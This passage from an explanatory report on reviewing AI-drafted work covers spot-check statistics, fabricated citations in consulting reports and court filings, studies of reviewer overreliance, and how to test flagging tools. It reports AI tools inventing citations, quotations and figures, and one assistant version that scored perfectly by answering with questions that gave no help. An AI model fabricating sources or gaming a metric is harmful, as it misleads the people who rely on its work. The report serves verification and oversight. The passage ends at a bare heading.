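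An automatic support check can do much of step 3, with the error rates described earlier. Automatic lookups in step 2 also produce false flags. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes a commercial tool that, by the company's account, catches 99 of 100 flawed citations. The tool flags any citation it can't verify online, including some good ones.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, that lawyers can use to compare a draft with court records.

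### Why a spot check misses invented figures

A busy reviewer may check a few figures and approve the rest if those are correct. Suppose a memo has 40 figures, three of them invented, and the reviewer checks ten at random. She misses all three only if they are all among the 30 she leaves unchecked. The chance is 30/40 for the first, then 29/39 for the second and 28/38 for the third:

(30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) = 24,360 / 59,280 = 41%

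If she checks 25, only 15 remain unchecked:

(15 × 14 × 13) / (40 × 39 × 38) = 2,730 / 59,280 = 5%

If *K* of the *N* figures in a draft are invented and a reviewer checks *n* figures at random, the chance of missing every invented one is C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

Even the 5% is less reassuring than it looks, because finding one invented figure is much easier than finding all three:

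| Figures checked, of 40 | Misses all three | Finds all three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 1% |
| 20 | 12% | 12% |
| 25 | 5% | 23% |
| 35 | 0.1% | 66% |
| 40 | 0% | 100% |

A reviewer who checks a sample of 25 figures and corrects the invented ones she finds will leave at least one invented figure in the memo 77% of the time. If she finds even one in the sample, she should check every figure.

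An invented figure is even harder to catch when it is the only one in the memo, as in Brennock's. Checking ten figures misses it 75% of the time, and checking 25 misses it 37.5% of the time. All these percentages also assume that she recognises every invented figure she checks. If she overlooks one in five of them, the chance of missing all three invented figures with 25 checks rises from 5% to 12%.

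Spot checks work well on very bad documents. GPTZero examined a KPMG report in which only five of 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Anyone who checked two at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one that was wrong or untraceable. A spot check can therefore be enough to reject a draft, but passing one is only weak evidence that the draft is sound.

### Ranking figures by consequence

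If the reviewer can't check everything, she should choose figures by what an error would cost. As in the rule for when to ask a question, she multiplies *p*, the chance of an error, by *L*, the loss if nobody notices. She then divides by *t*, the minutes that the check takes, and sorts the figures by

*p* × *L* / *t*

which is the expected loss that each minute of checking prevents. With guessed values for Brennock, the order would be:

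| Figure | Chance of error | Loss if unnoticed | Minutes to check | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 10% | 20,000 | 5 | 400 |
| Bank debt | 5% | 10,000 | 2 | 250 |
| Number of employees | 10% | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| Year founded | 10% | 20 | 4 | 0.5 |

If the loan officer's time costs the bank 1 per minute, every line is worth checking except the last, the founding year, which she can skip provided the memo labels it "not checked". The guesses can be far off without changing the order. A random check of ten figures would include the cash flow only one time in four, while a ranked check always starts with it.

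She shouldn't lower *p* just because a figure looks plausible. A better reason is that software copied it directly from a document.

The ranking doesn't work as well for citations in a published report. A reference on a minor point may have almost no effect on the conclusion, but readers who discover it is fake will doubt the rest. Looking up a source is also quick, so the reviewer should do step 2 for every source and save the ranking for the slower steps.

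### Testing the steps on consulting reports

Two Deloitte reports from 2025 failed the simplest checks. One, a 237-page study of the welfare system for the Australian government, cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media. ETSII UPM's *When AI «hallucinates»* adds that he identified up to 20 errors and complained that Deloitte had cited colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it.

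The other report was a 526-page document on health staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes an investigation by a local news outlet, the *Independent*, which found that Deloitte had used made-up papers in cost-effectiveness analyses and had credited real researchers with work they hadn't done. Deloitte's report listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author of one paper that "does not exist". She had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

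Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government and disclosed in a revised version of the report that it had used Azure OpenAI. In Canada, it admitted using AI "selectively" for a small number of citations. In both countries, the firm maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings. That might be true of a reference the findings don't depend on, but it is harder to accept for a paper used in a cost-effectiveness analysis. To support the claim, Deloitte would need to show the analysis without that paper.

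Step 4 also applies to the prices of these reports. Paoli gives them as $290,000 and just under $1.6 million. The first must be in US dollars, because the Australian government paid A$440,000. The second could be in US or Canadian dollars, which would make a large difference.

KPMG's October 2025 report on how companies use AI agents had a different problem. Most of its citations led somewhere real, if a reader could work out what they referred to. GPTZero found 28 that matched a real source but had a paraphrased title or other false details, and 12 that were too vague to trace. It also compared the sources with KPMG's claims:

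| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it | Couldn't be determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Real source, false details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague to trace (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 11 of the 28 with false details did. A reviewer who stopped after step 2 would have passed four citations that didn't fully support KPMG's claims, and might have rejected 11 sources that did.

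KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* quotes the firm as taking "the accuracy and integrity of its published content seriously" and reports that the firm was reviewing how the report came to be published. The bank UBS called KPMG's claims about it "factually incorrect", and The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* lists Britain's National Health Service and Transport for London among the others that objected. Before publishing a claim about a named organisation, a firm could email the organisation to ask whether it is true. This would also catch errors in the source itself, which none of the seven steps can.

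The accusations against Accenture date from November 2026 and mainly concern a 2025 paper on agriculture policy that it produced with IE University in Spain. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 15 of the paper's 89 citations. Accenture blamed "human error" and said there was "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it had reached this conclusion. It promised a corrected version, and the university promised to correct any errors it confirmed.

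GPTZero sells the tool it used in these investigations and concedes that its methods can't prove a language model was responsible. But the *Financial Times* checked examples from both the KPMG and Accenture reports and found errors. Whether a person or a model made them matters for the firms' reputations, but the same steps catch them either way.

These are some of the specific faults and the steps that would have caught them:

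| Fault | Report | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that real researchers never wrote | Deloitte, Canada | 2 |
| Invented quotation from a court judgment | Deloitte, Australia | 3 |
| Railway's use of AI agents, based on a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI | KPMG | 3 |
| User numbers for the health company Doctolib that seem to date from 2022 | KPMG | 4 |
| "Agents" at the telecoms company KPN, who are human in the source | KPMG | 4 |
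| 99.1% accuracy in detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador, from a study of African cocoa | Accenture | 4 |

One KPMG figure is harder to judge. The report cited "KPMG research" for the claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, gave 71% for a very similar measure, and the previous year's survey gave 64%. The 55% may come from another survey, or the wording may differ between "a" top priority and "the" top priority. A reviewer who reached step 3 would have had to find out which.

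Other large firms have had similar trouble. Raconteur reports that 16 of 27 citations in a 2025 EY Canada report were to nonexistent sources. In July 2026, The Next Web described four PwC Middle East reports with fake footnotes, including one footnote that ended in "chatgpt.com". Listing the sources, as in step 1, should have exposed that footnote.

None of these cases centred on wrong arithmetic or a missing fact, probably because such faults are harder for outsiders to detect, not because they are rare. An outsider can look up a citation in a minute, but may need the firm's working files to recompute a total and expert knowledge to recognise an omission.

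### What courts and professions require

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the best-known count of court cases involving hallucinated material. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). On 17 May, it was 1,455. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the total leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

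New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far, but it was only a little over half finished, and late additions could raise that count. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better models and tools. He doesn't consider hallucinations in court a major problem, given how few cases there are "all things considered".

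Counts for Britain are smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments that found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented, and the judge warned of the dangers of using AI output "without verification".

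Some courts now require this checking in their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a Florida rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This covers step 2 and at least part of step 3. In the case of the two fictitious citations, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court reiterated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. It struck the citations and the related arguments from the brief and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

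Penalties vary. The *Mata* lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, writing that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse". The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion.

Other professions impose similar duties through broader rules. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task, and warns that relying on AI output without appropriate verification could breach a lawyer's duty of competence. Auditors of companies listed in the United States must already document who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when, which is effectively step 7. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors holds authors responsible for the accuracy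 of AI-assisted text, including its citations.

Giving authors a duty does little unless someone checks that they have met it. In *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reports that GPTZero found more than 100 hallucinated citations in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, each of which had passed three or more reviewers. Peer reviewers mostly judge the research itself, so an editor who wants the references checked has to assign someone to do it.

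### Do the checks use up the time saved?

Suppose the loan officer takes six hours to write a memo by hand and one hour with the tool, which saves 300 minutes. If she checks 40 figures at three minutes each and spends 45 minutes on the other steps, the review takes 165 minutes, so she still saves 135 minutes overall.

The result depends mostly on how quickly she can find each figure. She saves no time if each figure takes (300 − 45) / 40, or about 6.4 minutes, to check. If the tool links each figure to the right passage, a check might take one minute, and she would save 215 minutes. If the tool gives no sources and the file is long, each check could easily take eight minutes, and she would finish sooner by writing the memo herself.

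This comparison is a little unfair to the tool, because people also copy figures from the wrong column, so a memo written by hand needs checking too. But someone who writes the memo has already read the accounts, while someone who receives a finished draft has to read them during the check.

Skipping the check doesn't always save time either, because someone else may have to do it. In a January 2026 ruling quoted by AFP, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that fake citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. The clients for the Deloitte reports presumably thought they were paying for this checking, but an academic and a local newspaper did it.

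## How well reviewers catch errors, and what helps them

The seven steps work only if the person following them recognises faults. The spot-check calculation assumed a loan officer who misses one invented figure in five, but doctors in experiments have missed a far higher share of errors. Researchers call accepting wrong AI output *overreliance*, and much of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine.

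### What doctors let through

In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor fixed all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

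The study had no comparison group, and some of these doctors might have overlooked the blood clot without any AI. Other experiments compare faulty advice with sound advice:

- *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.
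- *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms beside a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.
- *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* covers clinicians who diagnosed autism with the help of a tool that was sometimes wrong.

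| Reviewers | Score with sound advice | Score with faulty advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Pakistan | 84.9% | 73.3%, averaged over all six cases |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% |

The drop in the first row looks small partly because half of the cases in the faulty group came with sound advice. The adjusted gap between the groups was 14 points. If performance on the cases with sound advice was unaffected, the gap on the cases with faulty advice was about 28 points. The advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups consulted it.

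Planted errors might be unusually persuasive, so it is useful to study errors that an AI made by itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then answer again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Seeing the AI's answers raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

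In 48 decisions, the doctor started out right and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them, and the citations seemed to matter a great deal:

| Doctor's view of the AI's citations | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the AI's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so doctors already persuaded by the wrong answer may have rated its sources more favorably. Linking Brennock's outdated debt figure to a genuine balance sheet still carries this danger.

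A loan officer's work is closer to an analyst's than to a radiologist's, but comparable figures for analysts are harder to find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a field experiment with management consultants, but the experiment measured the quality of their work and their reliance on AI, not the share of errors they caught. The court cases show that lawyers miss invented citations, but not how often, because nobody counts the ones they remove before filing.

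### Looking for errors or finishing the job

Radiologists did much better when finding errors was the whole task. For *RadMatch* (2026), a test of software that grades radiology reports, four radiologists logged every error they found in reports with planted errors, without knowing how many each report contained.

| Planted errors in the report | Average errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
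| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

They also raised few false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of reports without planted errors. The averages are only approximate catch rates, because a logged error may not be a planted one, but they suggest that these readers found most of the planted errors.

Biro's doctors were instead getting replies ready to send. The two studies differ too much for a fair comparison, but the contrast is a reason for the bank to separate checking from approving. The loan officer could go through the memo once only to list its faults, then decide on the loan.

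### Errors that leave nothing on the page

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. It also reports that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as objective errors, which is surprising because a missing fact ought to be harder to notice than a false one. The comparison is rough because there were only four faulty drafts, and the doctors caught few errors of either kind. Five of the 20 doctors flagged the reply that failed to recognise the diabetic emergency.

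Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, directly measured how well clinicians catch omissions in AI-written summaries of medical records. Their software marks sentences in the original record that seem important but missing from the summary. Across 75 reviews, three clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions unaided and 60.3% with the marks, and the reviews took no longer with the marks.

The headline figure for the assisted reviews is higher, at 79.0%, because it also counts omissions that only the software flagged. These made up nearly a fifth of the omissions. The flags can also overwhelm reviewers. On the three sets of long documents, the software flagged 62% to 72% of the source sentences, so checking them all would be close to rereading the whole file.

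AI checkers have more trouble with omissions than people seem to. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one fact, which they removed, added or altered. They then had a language model score both notes against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight designs, the model gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several runs didn't make the checker usable.

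Having the model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note helped it catch omissions. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, still missing nearly two-thirds of them, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

The loan officer is better placed to spot missing information than Fox and colleagues' checker, because the bank has a list of required inputs and nobody can write such a list for everything a patient might mention.

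### Making the reviewer stop and think

*Cognitive forcing* makes a reviewer answer a question or make a decision before accepting a piece of work. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and compulsory pauses for the same purpose. In an earlier experiment on nutrition decisions, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing made people less likely to over-rely on an AI's suggestions, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating.

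Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of forcing on the plans that an AI shows before or beside its work. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans had one planted fault each, which were a wrong step, a missing step and some irrelevant steps, and each fault carried over into the draft. After a first look, people got one of four treatments:

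- **Assumptions:** they picked a step of the plan and worked out what the AI had taken for granted in it.
- **What if:** they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they did the assumptions exercise, then the what-if exercise.
- **None:** they clicked a button to proceed.

A loan officer doing the assumptions exercise on Brennock's projection might have to say what the step "take 2026 sales from the order book" relies on. The tool couldn't open the order book, and an officer who answers "that the tool could open the order book" is close to discovering this.

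People accepted faulty work least often with the assumptions exercise and most often with the what-if exercise. The difference between these two was the only statistically significant one in overreliance, so neither exercise clearly reduced it compared with the plain button. Doing both exercises was no better. The claim in the paper's summary that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively is stronger than this result supports.

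A second analysis in the paper makes the result harder to interpret. In the simple comparison, people judged the work most accurately with the assumptions exercise, followed by both exercises together, the plain button and the what-if exercise. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks reversed this order. The odds of an accurate judgment with the assumptions exercise were 0.45 times the odds with the plain button. People also judged plans with planted faults less accurately than sound ones in the simple comparison, but more accurately in the model.

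Ghosh and colleagues call the two orders consistent. One possible explanation is that the model counted inaccurate judgments, not the accurate ones described in the text. If so, the assumptions exercise roughly doubled the odds of an accurate judgment (1/0.45 ≈ 2.2). If the model is correct as printed, the exercise made accurate judgments less likely. The published results don't show which reading is correct, so the bank shouldn't build its review around this exercise yet.

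Interviews with 12 other people show how the assumptions question can help. One interviewee had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. The question prompted this person to return to the plan and notice that the AI had assumed access to information that the source material didn't contain. Preferences are a poor guide to what works, though. In the experiment, people who did both exercises rated them the most helpful but were not measurably more accurate than the other groups.

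Results in medicine are mixed as well. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a controlled trial from 2014, before today's AI tools, whose title refers to the "ineffectiveness" of cognitive forcing against bias in diagnosis. A simple form of forcing is to have the reviewer reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. The loan officer could decide first by writing down the debt figure and a rough view of the company from the accounts before she opens the memo. This takes a few minutes and gives her something to compare the memo with.

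### Warnings, training and deadlines

In Blanchard and colleagues' review, general disclaimers again had weak and mixed results. One made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. More specific information seems to help more. In three different domains, people detected more of an AI's errors when Cabrera and colleagues told them where it tended to fail. The bank could replace "AI can make mistakes" with "this tool sometimes puts last year's figure in this year's line".

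Long training does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. Every doctor in the Pakistan trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, yet faulty advice still lowered their scores. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Professional experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

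Explanations from the AI don't reliably help reviewers either. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Digital Health Insights reports on a study of skin lesions in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

There is less evidence on time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, people who over-rely on AI use its help differently from people who don't. This suggests that deadlines don't affect all reviewers in the same way, but the study doesn't give the bank catch rates with and without a deadline.

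### A second reader

Biro's results allow a rough estimate of what a second reviewer adds. If 13 of 20 doctors missed an error, a single doctor picked at random has a 65% chance of missing it. The chance that two doctors picked at random both miss it is

(13 × 12) / (20 × 19) = 41%

With three, it falls to 25%. For the diabetic emergency, which 15 doctors missed, two readers would both miss it 55% of the time.

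This assumes the second person reads the draft without knowing what the first one found, since someone who knows a colleague has approved it may read less closely. It also assumes both look for the same kind of fault. Extra readers don't help if none of them checks the references, as with the NeurIPS papers.

Two full reviews, at 165 minutes each, would also take longer than the 300 minutes of writing that the tool saved. A second reader who checks only the operating cash flow and the bank debt needs about seven minutes.

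Other AI models can act as the second reader. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the set-up of six cases with three faulty recommendations, but with 72 doctors trained in AI and a newer ChatGPT. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged the verdicts of three models from different families.

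The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. If faulty advice lowered their scores about as much as it did for the doctors in the earlier trial, the display recovered roughly half of the loss. Because the doctors saw both kinds of information together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since it was the only part that changed from case to case. Its rating also came from separate models, unlike the confidence scores that did little good in other experiments.

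### How careless reviewers behave

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what people do on screen before they accept an error. They had 77 people from two universities rank items for survival in an emergency, summarise an article and plan a trip, using a chatbot with plausible misinformation planted in its answers. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, and the researchers compared these records with how much of the misinformation ended up in the participants' final answers.

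People who let little through read the task carefully at the start. They moved around the page in small, specific steps, often edited text after pasting it, and worked more independently once they had verified an answer. Five habits went with letting more through:

- skipping the task description
- copying and pasting often, in whole sections
- going back to the chatbot's answers again and again
- jumping to the most prominent parts of the page instead of to specific passages
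- doubting an answer, asking the chatbot about it, and then accepting the misinformation anyway

Asking an AI tool to confirm its own answer can feel like checking, but it means consulting the source of the error a second time. A loan officer who asks the tool "Are you sure about the 412,000?" is doing this, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did.

These are correlations. Making reviewers read the task description may not help them catch more errors, because careful people may simply be more likely to do both. The habits are more useful as warning signs. If the bank's software records that the loan officer approved a 40-line memo without opening any documents, it could prompt her to check the cash flow before the memo goes to the committee.

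In real conversations, users don't visibly question most chatbot answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that the user could check. In 28.7% of them, the user's next message asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The rate was 30.3% in conversations that people had chosen to share publicly and 25.2% in those recorded with users' consent. The questioning was concentrated in some conversations, so many others had little or none.

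The records don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so people may have checked more than this. But they had little to click on, since 1.3% of the answers contained a written-out web address, though nearly 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority. Questioning an answer doesn't prove that a user checked it carefully either, since users can dispute correct answers.

### From the laboratory to the loan desk

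Errors were much more common in these experiments than they are likely to be in most daily work. They appeared in 4 of Biro's 18 drafts, 12 of the 40 later mammograms and half of the cases in the diagnosis trials. The participants also worked on invented or past cases, so a mistake would hurt nobody and they couldn't phone the patient.

Studies closer to practice report less alarming results. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate in only 0.6% of observations after seeing the AI's advice. The observations include every case where the advice was right, so the low percentage doesn't mean they caught nearly all of its errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether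 or not a chatbot had interviewed the patient first. The doctors don't seem to have copied its assessments, but the comparison doesn't show whether they noticed its mistakes.

Few studies directly measure how well reviewers catch errors in daily work. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on AI-written clinical notes, points out that the published evidence covers time saved and workload but doesn't establish whether doctors catch errors in the notes, or even review them.

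The bank can still use the laboratory results to estimate how often errors will reach the credit committee. Suppose the tool gets one figure in 100 wrong and a memo has 40 figures. If the loan officer misses a fifth of the wrong figures, about one memo in 13 will reach the committee with an error. If she misses two-thirds, as Biro's doctors did, almost one in four will. She knows the client and has the file, which should help her catch errors. But Biro and colleagues suspect that their doctors became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine, and she would have even less reason to stay alert with a tool that is right 99% of the time.

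## Testing whether the flags work

The figure of one error in 100 was a guess, and the bank can replace it with a measurement. To do this, it needs files in which it knows exactly what is missing. Finished memos are poorly suited to this test because nobody knows how many gaps they contain.

### Removing information on purpose

As in the audit of the form, the tester can remove one item from a complete loan file, here Brennock's 2025 cash-flow statement, and run the tool on both versions. The complete file is the *control*. The tool should report 236,000 from the control and flag the line for that figure when it runs on the incomplete copy.

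Deleting a document doesn't always delete the information in it. In the clinical notes used in Fox and colleagues' omission test, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. The researchers tried 126 times to remove a fact completely, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. If Brennock's management letter also mentions the 236,000, it is not an error for a tool to find the figure there.

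*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a program that deletes one sentence containing a number from a problem, then uses a language model to check whether the problem still has a solution. Only problems that have become unsolvable count as examples of missing information.

Without such a check, many test cases can be faulty. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations. Afrasyab later audited 33 of the shortened conversations and found that 14 still contained enough information to answer. In 24 of the 33, the message broke off mid-word, which makes the gap unusually easy to notice.

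A good test also includes gaps that are hard to notice. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) presents 274 problems damaged in six different ways, and several models coped better with a deleted number than with a damaged condition or qualifier. For Brennock, the test files could look like this:

| Test file | What might tempt the tool |
|---|---|
| 2025 cash-flow statement removed | The 2024 statement, which is still in the file |
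| Statement covers only January to September | Scaling nine months up to twelve |
| Statement removed, cash in the bank up by 70,000 | Treating borrowed money as money from operations |
| Currency removed from the accounts | The Dublin address on the management letter |
| Nothing removed | Nothing, so the tool should complete every line |

The nine-month statement is a partial gap, like those in Mohammadi's pilot. Each question had six versions of the material. Three covered one part each, one covered the first two parts, one covered the first and third, and one covered everything. The version that left out only the second part made it easy to draw the conclusion about free healthcare for the whole family.

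Someone should check the controls too, because if a control has an unnoticed gap, a correct flag will look like a false one. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes from public collections with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

When a tool searches outside sources, the tester has to save the results so that every version of the tool gets the same ones. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, replayed 117 recorded cases to test an assistant built on Claude that gives advice about storms and floods. An early version of the set included ten tsunami warnings, all of which turned out to be tests of the warning system.

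### Four outcomes

Each line of a test memo has one of four outcomes:

| | Tool makes an entry | Tool withholds and flags |
|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | Gap filled | Gap flagged |
| Information is present | Present item used | Present item wrongly withheld |

The tester can then calculate two rates:

filled-gap rate = gaps filled / all gaps

wrongly-withheld rate = present items withheld / all present items

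Neither the filled-gap rate nor the wrongly-withheld rate means much alone, because a tool can get 0% on the first by leaving every line blank and 0% on the second by completing every line.

Fadurudeen's results include two examples of this problem. The main measure was false reassurance, which meant that the assistant described conditions as calm while an official alert was active. One version answered all 69 alert cases by asking what the user was preparing for, so it scored 0% without giving any help. Another version received the official alerts but had only a basic prompt. It also scored 0%, but it raised an alarm in 28 of the 32 cases with no alert. Nearly all of these alarms were minor. The version in use scored 0% for both false reassurance and false alarms.

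A "used" item can still be wrong. If the tool enters the 2024 debt of 640,000 for 2025, the error counts neither as filling a gap nor as withholding information. The tester should therefore keep separate counts of misattributed items, strengthened claims, and lines that the tool drops without a flag.

Small tests can be misleading. If a tool fills none of the *n* gaps in a test, the true rate at which it fills gaps could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 19% with 16 gaps and 1% with 300. Fadurudeen told an assistant without access to alerts to admit that it couldn't see them. This seemed to eliminate false reassurance in a 16-case pilot, but in the full test 45% of the responses were falsely reassuring.

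The bank should also set its definitions and pass marks before it runs the test. Fadurudeen wrote more detailed grading categories after a first round of labelling, and these lowered the false-reassurance rate of the version in use from 9.1% to 0%. The new categories may well be better, but readers have to trust that the result didn't influence how Fadurudeen wrote them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

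Suppose a batch of memos contains 200 claims, 10 of them unsupported. The bank's detector catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Supported | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Only 8 of the 27 flags, or 30%, are correct, and two unsupported claims remain unflagged. The percentage is low because, as in the earlier check of 40 memo lines, sound items far outnumber faulty ones, here by 19 to 1.

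The *base rate* is the share of all claims that are unsupported. If the base rate is *b*, the detector catches a share *d* of unsupported claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of supported ones, the share of flags that are right is

*b* × *d* / [*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

If the bank switches to a better writing tool and only two of the 200 claims are unsupported, the same detector's flags will be right 7% of the time. In a test where half of the claims are unsupported, the flags would be right 89% of the time, and a company selling the detector could truthfully advertise that figure.

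Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid found a similar problem in a real system (*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, 2026). Their software compared AI answers about heart disease with medical guidelines, and they checked all 606 of its flags by hand. Only 284 (47%) marked genuine errors. In another 235, the flagged claim agreed with the guidelines, and in the rest it followed a different source or a different version of the guidelines.

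The system also missed many errors. A doctor reviewed 100 claims that the system had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. From this sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. That estimate is higher than the 284 errors the system caught, but the plausible range is 95 to 963.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) got better results from a checker for published AI papers, with 83% of 316 flags correct. They had selected papers in which the checker suspected a serious mistake, so this rate may not hold for a typical paper. Their method is worth copying because it measures both the share of flags that are correct on real work and the share of errors caught. The checker caught 60% of the 90 errors they planted.

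### What people do with false flags

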